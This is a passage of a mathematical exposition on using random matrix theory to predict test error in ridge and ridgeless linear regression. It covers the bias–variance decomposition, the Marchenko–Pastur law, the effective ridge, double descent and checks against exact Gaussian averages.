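# Random-matrix predictions of test error in linear regression: the heuristics and the proofs

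## Ridge regression, test error and the matrices behind them

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum xᵀβ of p input features x, and estimates the weights β from n training examples. Its test error is the expected squared error on an example not used to estimate β. The formulas of classical statistics describe this error well when n is much larger than p, but fail when n and p are of similar size. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries, gives better formulas in that case.

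That situation is also of interest outside statistics. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well. If training moves a network's weights only slightly from their starting values, the network is close to a function that is linear in those weights, and training it amounts to a linear regression with a very large p. This correspondence holds only for such "lazy" training and fails when a network learns its own features.

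### The model and its estimators

Stack the n training inputs as the rows of an n × p matrix X and the n outputs in a vector y. The model is

y = Xβ + ε.

The rows of X are independent, with mean zero and population covariance Σ, the p × p matrix whose entries are the true covariances between pairs of features. The noise ε is independent of X, and its entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ². The weights β are fixed and unknown.

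Ridge regression, which Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, credit to Hoerl and Kennard (1970), chooses the vector b that minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖².

The ridge parameter λ > 0 sets the price of large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution

β̂ = RXᵀy/n, with Σ̂ = XᵀX/n and R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹.

Here Σ̂ is the sample covariance, the estimate of Σ from the training inputs, and R is its resolvent. The eigenvalues of Σ̂ are nonnegative, so R exists for every positive λ, even when p exceeds n and Σ̂ has no inverse. Works on random matrices usually write the resolvent as (Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹ for a complex number z. Ridge regression is the case z = −λ.

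The ridgeless estimator is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. With fewer features than examples, it is ordinary least squares, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors generally fit the training data exactly, and the ridgeless estimator is the shortest of them. Hastie and colleagues recall that gradient descent on the squared training error, started from zero with a small enough step, converges to the same vector. This is one reason to study an estimator with no penalty.

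### Bias and variance

Hold the training inputs X fixed, and average over the noise in the training labels and over a fresh example (x₀, y₀). The noise in y₀ is independent of everything else, so

test error = σ² + E[(x₀ᵀ(β̂ − β))² | X].

No predictor can remove the noise variance σ² from the test error. The rest is the excess test error, which equals E[(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β) | X] after averaging over the test input x₀. This quantity is still random because it depends on the training inputs X. It can be predicted only if nearly every draw of X gives nearly the same value when n and p are large.

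Substituting the model into the ridge solution gives β̂ = RΣ̂β + RXᵀε/n. Since R(Σ̂ + λI) = I, the product RΣ̂ equals I − λR, and therefore

β̂ − β = −λRβ + RXᵀε/n.

The same identity opens the random-matrix derivation in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026). Now insert it into the excess test error. The cross term vanishes because ε has mean zero given X. The noise term contributes (σ²/n²)·tr(ΣRXᵀXR), which equals (σ²/n)·tr(ΣRΣ̂R), and Σ̂ commutes with its own resolvent. The result is

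excess test error = λ²βᵀRΣRβ + (σ²/n)·tr(ΣΣ̂R²).

The bias λ²βᵀRΣRβ is the error that would remain with noiseless labels, because the penalty pulls the weights away from β. The variance (σ²/n)·tr(ΣΣ̂R²) is the error from fitting the noise. This decomposition is exact for every n, p and X. In the ridgeless limit, λR becomes the projection onto the directions orthogonal to every training input, so the bias is zero whenever the inputs span the whole space.

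All the randomness now sits in Σ̂ and R, and predicting test error has become a matter of predicting one quadratic form and one trace. The trace simplifies further. Because Σ̂R² = R − λR², and −R² is the derivative of R with respect to λ,

variance = (σ²/n)·d/dλ [λ·tr(ΣR)].

A formula for tr(ΣR) as a function of λ is therefore enough to compute the variance. The bias is harder because Σ appears between two copies of R and in general does not commute with them. In *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, Stark and Dörnemann (2026) prove that this Σ can be replaced by Σ̂, up to a known scalar factor and a small error. The resulting expression, RΣ̂R, can be written in terms of R and its derivative, as before.

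### Sample against population covariance

When p stays fixed and n grows, Σ̂ can be replaced by Σ everywhere. Each entry of Σ̂ is an average of n independent terms and converges to the matching entry of Σ, so the eigenvalues and traces of the resolvent converge too, as Loureiro (2025) explains in *Introduction to the asymptotic analysis of random matrices*. For least squares, this replacement gives a variance of σ²p/n. Lin derives this estimate in *The generalization error computation for linear models*, then shows that it fails at p = n.

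Many small errors in Σ̂ add up to a large one. If the inputs are isotropic (Σ = I) with independent features, an off-diagonal entry of Σ̂ should be 0 but is typically about 1/√n in size. With n = p = 1000 that is about 0.03, but a row of Σ̂ contains 999 such entries, and their squares add up to about p/n = 1, as much as the square of the diagonal entry. More generally, Loureiro quotes a bound from Vershynin's textbook for inputs with light tails. With high probability, the error of Σ̂ in its worst direction is at most a constant times √(p/n) + p/n, relative to the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This bound is small only if p/n is small.

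In the proportional regime, where n and p grow together and γ = p/n stays between fixed positive bounds, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ do settle down, though to the wrong values. For isotropic inputs every eigenvalue of Σ equals 1. The histogram of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ converges to the Marchenko–Pastur density

√((x − a)(b − x)) / (2πγx), between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

If γ > 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n examples cannot span more than n directions. Loureiro simulates 500-dimensional Gaussian inputs at γ = 1/2 and γ = 2 and overlays the density on the histograms. Half of the eigenvalues are zero at γ = 2, so someone who saw only that histogram might well infer low-dimensional structure that the data do not have.

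The spread of the sample eigenvalues matters for test error because least squares inverts Σ̂. The eigenvalues still average 1, but for γ < 1 their inverses average 1/(1 − γ), because small eigenvalues have large inverses. The variance therefore tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ), a known limit that Hastie and colleagues restate, and the shortcut's σ²γ is too low at every such γ.

| γ = p/n | Range of sample eigenvalues (true value 1) | Variance if Σ̂ were Σ | Limiting variance |
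|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.010 σ² | 0.010 σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.10 σ² | 0.11 σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.50 σ² | 1.00 σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 0.90 σ² | 9.00 σ² |

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices*, trace the tools for such calculations to the statistician Wishart, who introduced random covariance matrices into multivariate analysis in 1928, and to the physicist Wigner, who used random matrices to model the energy levels of heavy nuclei in 1955. Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting spectrum of sample covariance matrices in the proportional regime in 1967. According to Hastie and colleagues, Dicker computed the limiting test error of ridge regression for isotropic Gaussian inputs in a 2016 paper, and Dobriban and Wager extended the result to general Σ.

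### Stieltjes transforms and deterministic equivalents

Random matrix theory rarely works with a histogram of eigenvalues directly. It uses the Stieltjes transform, which for a probability distribution μ on the real line is

m(z) = ∫ μ(dx)/(x − z),

for any z outside the range of μ. If μ puts weight 1/p on each eigenvalue of Σ̂, then m(z) is (1/p)·tr(Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹, and at z = −λ it is the average eigenvalue of R. Nothing is lost in the translation. The density of μ at a point x is the limit of Im m(x + iη)/π as η falls to zero, and a sequence of distributions converges to μ exactly when their transforms converge to m at every z above the real axis. For the Marchenko–Pastur law the transform is explicit:

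m(−λ) = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ).

At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, this is 1.48. Replacing Σ̂ with Σ = I would give 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91.

A Stieltjes transform is an average over all directions, and the bias concerns one direction, that of β. To cover both, Stark and Dörnemann define a deterministic equivalent of a random matrix A as a non-random matrix B for which

tr[Θ(A − B)] → 0

in probability or almost surely, for every Θ in some class of non-random test matrices. With Θ = I/p this is a statement about the Stieltjes transform; with Θ = ββᵀ it concerns the quadratic form βᵀAβ.

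Whether A and B count as equivalent depends on the class of test matrices. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) requires uᵀ(A − B)v → 0 for all fixed vectors u and v of bounded length, which is strong enough for the bias and implies the trace version when the matrices are bounded. Loureiro requires only that (1/p)·tr[Θ(A − B)] vanish for bounded Θ. This condition barely constrains B along a single direction, because a bounded quadratic form divided by p goes to zero whatever B is.

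For isotropic inputs, the equivalent of R is m(−λ)·I. The two matrices have very different eigenvalues. At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, those of R run from 0.33 to 5.4, while those of the equivalent all equal 1.48. But for a unit vector u chosen before the data are drawn, uᵀRu is close to 1.48, because it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of R and the weights are spread almost evenly over the random eigenvectors. The agreement fails if u is chosen using the data, for example as the top eigenvector of Σ̂. For general Σ, the standard equivalent depends on Σ and a single number κ, the effective ridge, which is larger than λ.

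Products need separate treatment because squaring the equivalent of R does not give the equivalent of R². In the same example, the average eigenvalue of R² is 3.45, whereas 1.48² is 2.20. Differentiating the equivalent of −R in λ gives the right answer, since the derivative of −R is R² and Stark and Dörnemann prove that their equivalent remains valid after differentiation.

### Four kinds of claim

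Formulas for test error come with very different support, and four kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

A heuristic derivation reaches a formula through plausible steps that nobody has justified for the model at hand, such as replacing a random trace by its average. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) derive formulas for a wide range of ridge models this way in a few lines of algebra. They assume that the relevant traces approach non-random values, and refer readers elsewhere for the conditions and the proof. Such formulas are often correct, but the derivation alone gives little guidance on which data would make them fail.

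Dobriban and Wager assume that the inputs have the form X = ZΣ^{1/2}, where Z has independent, identically distributed entries, and that the weights β are random with equal variance in every direction. Under further conditions on the moments and on Σ, they prove that the test error of ridge regression converges almost surely as n and p grow with p/n → γ. Their theorem does not show how close the test error is to its limit at a given size, such as n = 500.

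Stark and Dörnemann bound the gap between the actual and the predicted excess test error. If λ lies in a fixed interval away from zero and the inputs are built from independent entries with bounded fourth moments, the gap is at most of order ‖β‖²/√n + σ²/n, in probability. Quadrupling n halves the first term, which comes from the bias, and quarters the second, which comes from the variance. The variance term shrinks faster because the variance averages over many directions, and errors in different directions largely cancel.

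Some rates cannot be used to compute an error bound at, say, n = 500, because their constants are not given. Hastie and colleagues prove bounds that hold at every finite n and p, with probability at least 1 − Cn⁻ᴰ for any chosen D, but they do not give the value of C. The error in their bounds shrinks like n^(−1/7) for the ridgeless estimator and almost like n^(−1/2) for ridge. The constants in *Quantitative deterministic equivalent of sample covariance matrices with a general dependence structure* (2022) are also implicit, and Fan and colleagues state their bounds using stochastic domination, a notation designed to hide constants and slowly growing factors.

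A finite-sample bound with stated constants does allow that substitution. A standard example, which Loureiro uses in part of a proof, concerns a function of independent standard Gaussian variables that changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. The probability that the function exceeds its mean by more than t is at most exp(−t²/(2L²)). With L = 0.01 and t = 0.05, that is about 4 in a million. The inequality bounds fluctuations around the mean but does not give the mean, which must also be found to predict test error. None of the ridge results above is proved entirely with bounds that have stated constants. In practice, researchers use simulation to check the formulas at finite sample sizes. Dobriban and Wager compared their limiting formula for regularised discriminant analysis, a classification method related to ridge regression, with simulated error rates at sample sizes as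 small as 500, and judged it accurate. That supports the formula at those sizes for the two covariance structures they simulated.

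## Unstructured inputs: the calculation in its simplest form

The simplest inputs are white noise, with independent features that each have mean zero and variance one. Then Σ = I, and in the limit the excess test error depends only on γ, λ, the noise variance σ² and the squared length of the true weights, r² = ‖β‖². Such features have little practical use, and *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) uses them only for clarity, before moving to a more general model. But they make it possible to do the whole calculation by hand and see every approximation.

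With Σ = I the excess test error becomes

excess test error = λ²βᵀR²β + (σ²/n)·tr(Σ̂R²).

The goal of the calculation is to find an equation that the average eigenvalue of the resolvent, m̂ = tr(R)/p, nearly satisfies. Loureiro sketches the same argument for any Σ and refers to a 1995 paper by Silverstein for the full proof.

### Removing one example

Take the identity R(Σ̂ + λI) = I, write Σ̂ as the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, take traces and divide by p:

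1 = λm̂ + (1/p)·Σᵢ xᵢᵀRxᵢ/n.

Each term xᵢᵀRxᵢ/n is the leverage of example i, meaning the weight that the fitted value at xᵢ puts on its own label yᵢ. It is awkward to evaluate because R depends on xᵢ. So let R₋ᵢ be the resolvent computed without example i, that is, R₋ᵢ = (Σ̂ − xᵢxᵢᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after the addition of a rank-one matrix, gives

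R = R₋ᵢ − R₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀR₋ᵢ / (n + xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ).

Put xᵢ on both sides and write qᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n. The leverage is then qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ), and

1 = λm̂ + (1/p)·Σᵢ qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ).

This equation holds exactly for every data matrix, random or not. Its advantage over the first equation is that xᵢ and R₋ᵢ are independent.

### Three approximations

**Quadratic-form step.** This step replaces qᵢ by tr(R₋ᵢ)/n. For a fixed matrix A and a vector x of independent features with mean zero and variance one, xᵀAx has mean tr(A). If A is symmetric, the variance of xᵀAx is at most a constant times tr(A²), where the constant depends on the fourth moment of the features and equals 2 for Gaussian ones. The eigenvalues of R₋ᵢ are at most 1/λ, so the error in qᵢ is at most of order √p/(nλ), which shrinks like 1/√n. Loureiro uses the Hanson–Wright inequality here, which implies that large errors are exponentially unlikely when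 the features have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

The error for a single example is still considerable at moderate sizes. With n = 200, p = 100, λ = 0.1 and Gaussian features, qᵢ is typically 0.74, give or take 0.13.

The leave-one-out step replaces tr(R₋ᵢ) with tr(R), which includes the removed example. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the two traces differ by (xᵢᵀR₋ᵢ²xᵢ/n)/(1 + qᵢ), which is at most 1/λ for any data. After division by n, the error is at most 1/(nλ), so every qᵢ has the same approximate value, tr(R)/n = γm̂.

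**Averaging step.** We replace each qᵢ in the sum with γm̂ and assume that the errors from the quadratic-form step cancel over the n examples. In the example above, 200 independent errors of size 0.13 would average to about 0.009. But the errors are not independent, because each R₋ᵢ depends on all the other examples. Proving that they still cancel is difficult, and one published lemma on the subject turned out to be false.

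The limit of m̂ at a fixed λ > 0 does not depend on the errors in the qᵢ cancelling. The function q/(1 + q) has slope at most 1, so the average error in the sum is no larger than the typical error in a single qᵢ, which goes to zero. The averaging step reduces the error from about 1/√n to about 1/n. It is necessary when the target is a single direction instead of a trace, as with the bias.

### The quadratic equation

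After the three steps, the random m̂ gives way to a number m that solves

1 = λm + m/(1 + γm).

The right-hand side increases in m with slope at least λ, so an m̂ that nearly solves the equation must lie near m. Multiplying out gives

γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m − 1 = 0.

The two roots have opposite signs, and m̂ is an average of positive eigenvalues, so m is the positive root:

m = [S − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ), with S = √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ).

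This is the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law at −λ. S also measures how sensitive the answer is, because a small error δ in the quadratic equation moves its root by about δ/S. At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, S is 0.75. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.001, S is 0.06, so the same error moves the root about twelve times as far.

The rest of the calculation is simplest in terms of

g(λ) = λm = [S − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γ),

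which approximates the average of λ/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ̂. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, ridge regression shrinks the noiseless fit by exactly the fraction λ/(s + λ). So g is the average shrinkage.

The factor 1 + γm in the equation has a meaning as well. For Σ = I the effective ridge is κ = λ(1 + γm) = λ + γg, the penalty that the model behaves as if it had. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, works out what happens to it as λ goes to zero:

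- For γ < 1, κ vanishes in proportion to λ, as λ/(1 − γ).
- For γ = 1, κ vanishes much more slowly, as √λ.
- For γ > 1, κ tends to γ − 1, so a model with more features than examples keeps a penalty even when nobody has imposed one.

### Variance and bias

The previous section wrote the variance as (σ²/n)·d/dλ[λ·tr(ΣR)]. With Σ = I this is σ²γ times the derivative of λm̂, and replacing λm̂ by g gives

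variance = σ²γ·g′(λ) = (σ²/2)·[(1 + γ + λ)/S − 1].

Two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart, so differentiating an approximation needs justification. Differentiation is valid here because λ/(s + λ) is a concave function of λ for every eigenvalue s ≥ 0, and when concave functions converge pointwise to a differentiable limit, their derivatives converge too.

The bias is λ²βᵀR²β, which involves only the direction of β. For Gaussian inputs, symmetry settles the matter. Rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average of βᵀR²β is the same for every β of length r, and it equals r² times the average of tr(R²)/p. Hastie and colleagues use this argument to explain why only the length of β matters. Since R² = −dR/dλ,

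bias = −λ²r²·dm/dλ = r²·(g − λg′).

Inputs that are independent but not Gaussian lack this symmetry, and the three steps have to do the work. Put β on both sides of R(Σ̂ + λI) = I and remove one example as before:

r² = λβᵀRβ + (1/n)·Σᵢ (xᵢᵀβ)(βᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ)/(1 + qᵢ).

The quadratic-form step replaces each product (xᵢᵀβ)(βᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ) by its mean, βᵀR₋ᵢβ. This is a poor approximation for a single example, because the product varies by about as much as its mean. It is accurate only when averaged over the n examples, with an error of order 1/√n, which is the rate in Stark and Dörnemann's bound for the bias. With this replacement, the calculation gives βᵀRβ ≈ r²m, as does the symmetry argument.

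Altogether,

excess test error = r²·(g − λg′) + σ²γ·g′.

At γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1, g is 0.148 and g′ is 1.138. The bias is therefore 0.035r² and the variance 0.569σ².

### Ridgeless regression and the peak

As λ goes to zero, S tends to |1 − γ|. For γ < 1, g tends to 0 and the bias vanishes. For γ > 1, g tends to 1 − 1/γ. The derivative g′ stays finite unless γ = 1, and the formula becomes

excess test error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

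excess test error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The derivation takes n to infinity first and then λ to zero. Reversing the order gives the same result when γ ≠ 1, because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ then stays close to (1 − √γ)², and a tiny penalty barely affects eigenvalues of that size.

For γ > 1, the bias is the squared length of the part of β outside the span of the training inputs. That span is a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, so on average it contains a fraction n/p of β's squared length, r². The average bias is therefore r²(1 − n/p).

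The variance goes to infinity as γ approaches 1 from either side. The test error therefore rises as p approaches n and falls again beyond it, even though every model with p > n fits its noisy training labels exactly. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named this pattern double descent, after a curve in which the error first falls as extra features help, then climbs to a peak and falls again. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) lists earlier examples of such curves, going back to about 1989.

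Small eigenvalues cause the peak, because the ridgeless variance is σ²/n times the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues s of Σ̂. At γ = 0.95, the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law is about 0.0006. With n = 200 and p = 190, the law predicts that about eight of the 190 eigenvalues fall below 0.01 and that they contribute about 70% of the variance.

These directions exist because, near n = p, a new input is almost a linear combination of the earlier ones. For p ≥ n, an input's squared length averages p, but its squared distance from the span of the other n − 1 inputs averages only p − n + 1. At n = p = 200, these averages are 200 and 1. The inputs therefore vary very little along the new direction, and label noise dominates the regression's estimate of the weight there.

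A small eigenvalue does its damage only in company. Let vⱼ be the eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue sⱼ, and let uⱼ = Xvⱼ/√(nsⱼ) be the matching unit vector in the space of training labels. The noise part of the prediction error at a test input x₀ is then

Σⱼ (x₀ᵀvⱼ)(uⱼᵀε)/√(nsⱼ).

For a term to be large, the eigenvalue must be small, the test input must have a component along vⱼ, and the label noise must have one along uⱼ. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* tests this account on three real datasets (on California housing, diabetes and life expectancy) and a synthetic one. Least squares produced a spike at n = p on all four. The spike shrank or disappeared when the experimenters

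- deleted the small singular values of X,
- projected the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training inputs, or
- replaced the labels by the predictions of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, which leaves no noise.

The formula agrees on the last point: with σ² = 0 the excess error at γ = 1 is zero.

Beyond the peak, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue moves away from zero again, and the estimator behaves increasingly like a penalised one. At γ = 2 the effective ridge is κ = 1. Hastie and colleagues explain the second descent through the length of the weight vector. With more columns in X, the shortest vector that fits the same labels can spread its weight over more coordinates. They find that its squared length tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1, which decreases as γ grows.

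How far the error falls in the second descent depends on the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². Hastie and colleagues compare the ridgeless estimator with one that always predicts zero, whose excess error is r². If r² ≤ σ², the ridgeless estimator is worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1. If r² > σ², its excess error has a local minimum at γ = r/(r − σ) and then rises back towards r². The lowest error in this model always occurs with more examples than features.

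Because r² is held fixed as p grows, each point on the curve is a different regression problem with its own true weights. Bach argues for this reason that most of the linear-regression analysis of Hastie and colleagues does not show double descent in the proper sense. Belkin and colleagues avoid this by fixing a problem with D features and regressing on a random subset of p of them, so that the omitted features act as additional noise. With D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives a total test error of 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, with an infinite peak in between. Using every feature is the best choice, but there is still no first descent, because the error rises from p = 0. If the features enter in order of importance instead of at random, the best model has p ≤ n.

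A ridge penalty λ removes the peak, because an eigenvalue s then contributes s/(s + λ)² to the variance, which is at most 1/(4λ). Hastie and colleagues, as well as Dobriban and Wager, find that the best choice is λ = σ²γ/r², which gives an excess error of σ²γm. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, this error is 0.37 at γ = 0.95 and 0.41 at γ = 1.05, while the ridgeless formula gives about 5 at both.

### A check against exact averages

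Suppose n = 200, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. For Gaussian inputs, the average ridgeless error is known exactly at every n and p, so the formula can be checked against it without simulation.

When p > n, the ridgeless variance is σ²·tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹], and the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the reciprocal of the squared distance from xᵢ to the span of the other training inputs. For Gaussian inputs, this squared distance is distributed as a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, which is a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. Its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1), so summing over the n examples gives an average variance of σ²n/(p − n − 1). When p < n, the same argument with the columns of X in place of the rows gives σ²p/(n − p − 1). Belkin and colleagues derive the p > n formula from the inverse Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and credit the p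 < n formula to Breiman and Freedman. The average bias for p > n is exactly r²(1 − n/p), so the discrepancy is entirely in the variance.

| p | Bias (formula) | Variance (formula) | Excess error (formula) | Exact Gaussian average | Standard deviation between training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.005 |
| 190 | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 5.28 | 0.91 |
| 210 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 5.60 | 0.96 |
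| 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.035 |

The formula is accurate to 1% or better far from the peak and about 10% too low near it. The exact variance is larger than the predicted one by a factor of d/(d − 1), where d is the gap |p − n|. That factor is 1.005 at p = 400, 1.11 at p = 210 and 2 at p = 202. Closeness to the peak therefore depends on the difference between p and n as well as their ratio. With n = 2000 and p = 1900, γ is still 0.95, but the formula is only 1% too low.

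The quadratic-form step accounts for the pattern. The squared distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs is a quadratic form, xᵢᵀ(I − P)xᵢ, where P is the projection onto that span. Replacing it by its mean means replacing a chi-squared variable by its number of degrees of freedom. At p = 400 that number is 201, and the variable typically differs from it by 10%. At p = 210 it is 11, and the typical difference is 43%. Averaging over examples does not remove this error, because the variance depends on the reciprocals of the squared distances, and unusually short distances raise the average reciprocal by more than unusually long ones lower it.

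The exact average is infinite for p = 199, 200 and 201. Any particular training set has a finite error, but sets with nearly dependent inputs are common enough to make the mean diverge. The formula is infinite only at p = 200 and gives about 50 at p = 199 and p = 201.

The last column of the table, which also follows from the Gaussian distribution, shows how much the excess error varies with the draw of X. At p = 190 this spread is 0.91, larger than the formula's error of 0.53, so a single experiment could hardly show that the formula is too low. At p = 400 almost all of the spread comes from the bias, which depends on how the single direction β lies relative to the training inputs.

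A penalty makes the formulas accurate at much smaller sizes. Dobriban and Wager compared their ridge formula with simulations for two non-isotropic covariances, one with only 16 features and the other with 20 examples. The simulated errors, averaged over many runs, were close to the predictions.

Belkin and colleagues also bound the error for a single training set, with explicit constants. For any ε between 0 and 1, their theorem keeps the noise part of the error within a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) of its predicted value. The probability of failure is at most the sum of four exponential terms. At n = 200 and p = 400, one of those terms exceeds 1 for every ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At γ = 2, guaranteeing ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 40 million examples, though the formula is accurate at far smaller sizes.

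### What was proved, and when

The γ < 1 half of the formula is older. Breiman and Freedman computed the exact average for Gaussian inputs with p ≤ n in 1983. Hastie and colleagues trace the limit σ²γ/(1 − γ) to a 2007 book by Serdobolskii and a 2004 monograph on wireless communications by Tulino and Verdú. The limit requires only finite fourth moments and is the same for every Σ whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, because Σ cancels out of the least-squares variance.

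For ridge regression with Σ = I, Dobriban and Wager cite El Karoui (2013) and Dicker (2014). Engineers already knew part of the answer, because with Σ = I the excess test error equals the squared error of the estimated weights, which the wireless literature had studied in detail. Dobriban and Wager's own theorem, first posted in 2015, includes the isotropic ridge formula as a special case. It requires finite twelfth moments, and it does not directly cover the ridgeless estimator because it also requires a fixed positive λ. In 2017, Advani and Saxe studied isotropic Gaussian inputs again, with neural networks in mind, and reproduced several effects seen in network training.

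Hastie and colleagues proved the ridgeless formula on both sides of the peak in 2019. Their theorem gives almost sure convergence for independent, identically distributed features with slightly more than four finite moments and any fixed β of length r. They rely on a 2011 theorem of Rubio and Mestre for the hard part, the behaviour of the resolvent along the single direction β. Belkin and colleagues published the exact Gaussian averages for p > n at about the same time. By October 2026 the isotropic formula was standard enough that *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* presented it as a well-known theorem, with separate proofs for γ < 1 and γ > 1.

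All the limit theorems exclude γ = 1 for the ridgeless estimator, and they do not cover the case where p − n stays at 10 while n grows. A 2022 theorem by Cheng and Montanari (summarised in Montanari's *Overparametrized models*, 2025) controls the ratio of the actual to the predicted excess error instead of their difference. It also allows infinitely many features, under conditions on how the eigenvalues of Σ decay.

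## Inputs with an arbitrary covariance

Real inputs usually vary far more in some directions than in others, and the target may depend mainly on the strong directions or mainly on the weak ones. A model with white-noise inputs leaves out both effects, because the inputs vary equally in all directions and the test error depends on β only through its length. The three approximations of the previous section also work for a general Σ, and they give a formula that depends on the eigenvalues of Σ and the direction of β.

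Suppose the inputs have the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one. Let ηⱼ be the eigenvalues of Σ and βⱼ the component of β along the j-th eigenvector. The signal variance, which is the variance of the noiseless part xᵀβ of the label, is then Σⱼ ηⱼβⱼ².

### The effective ridge

For Σ = I a single trace was enough. A general Σ does not commute with R, so the calculation has to follow the whole matrix. Start again from R(Σ̂ + λI) = I and remove one example at a time. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives Rxᵢ = R₋ᵢxᵢ/(1 + qᵢ), with qᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n as before, and so

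I = λR + (1/n)·Σᵢ R₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ/(1 + qᵢ).

This is still exact. The quadratic-form step replaces qᵢ by tr(ΣR₋ᵢ)/n, and the leave-one-out step replaces that by q = tr(ΣR)/n, which is the same for every example. The averaging step then replaces xᵢxᵢᵀ, a matrix of rank one, by Σ. As before, this can hold only on average over the n examples and along directions chosen without looking at the data. The result is

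I ≈ λR + RΣ/(1 + q).

Solving for R and writing κ = λ(1 + q) gives the deterministic equivalent

R ≈ (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The number q itself depends on R. Multiplying the equivalent by Σ and taking the trace gives q ≈ (κ/λ)·df₁(κ)/n, where

df₁(κ) = tr Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ = Σⱼ ηⱼ/(ηⱼ + κ).

Substituting this into κ = λ(1 + q) leaves one equation for one unknown:

κ = λ + κ·df₁(κ)/n.

The equation κ = λ + κ df₁(κ)/n has exactly one positive solution when λ > 0. Dividing by κ gives 1 = λ/κ + df₁(κ)/n, whose right-hand side falls steadily from infinity to zero as κ grows, so it equals 1 exactly once. The solution is always larger than λ. As λ goes to zero, κ also goes to zero if Σ has fewer than n nonzero eigenvalues. If Σ has more than n nonzero eigenvalues, κ tends to the positive solution of df₁(κ) = n.

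### From the resolvent to the test error

The variance needs nothing more than tr(ΣR). In the first section it took the form (σ²/n)·d/dλ[λ·tr(ΣR)], and λ·tr(ΣR) is now approximately κ·df₁(κ). The derivative of κ·df₁(κ) with respect to κ is

df₂(κ) = tr Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻² = Σⱼ ηⱼ²/(ηⱼ + κ)².

The equation for κ can also be read as λ = κ − κ·df₁(κ)/n, so dλ/dκ = 1 − df₂/n. Putting the two derivatives together,

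variance = σ²·(df₂/n)/(1 − df₂/n).

The bias λ²βᵀRΣRβ has a Σ between its two resolvents. Atanasov and colleagues turn it into a derivative. They add a small multiple JΣ to the sample covariance and define R_J = (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)⁻¹, whose derivative at J = 0 is −RΣR. The three steps apply to R_J as they did to R, and they give R_J ≈ (κ_J/λ)(Σ + κ_J·I)⁻¹, where κ_J solves

λ/κ_J = J + 1/(1 + κ_J·df₁(κ_J)/(λn)).

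Differentiating at J = 0 gives dκ_J/dJ = −(κ²/λ)/(1 − df₂/n), and the bias follows:

bias = κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β/(1 − df₂/n).

Differentiating the approximation is safe for the same reason as in the isotropic case, since βᵀR_Jβ is convex in J.

Adding the bias, the variance and the irreducible noise σ² gives the general formula:

test error = [κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β + σ²]/(1 − df₂/n).

If Σ = I and γ > 1, then κ → γ − 1 and df₂/n → 1/γ as λ → 0. The formula then reduces to σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), as it should.

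### What each factor measures

The equivalent of R also gives the average fitted weights. Along the j-th eigenvector, ridge regression recovers on average a fraction

Lⱼ = ηⱼ/(ηⱼ + κ)

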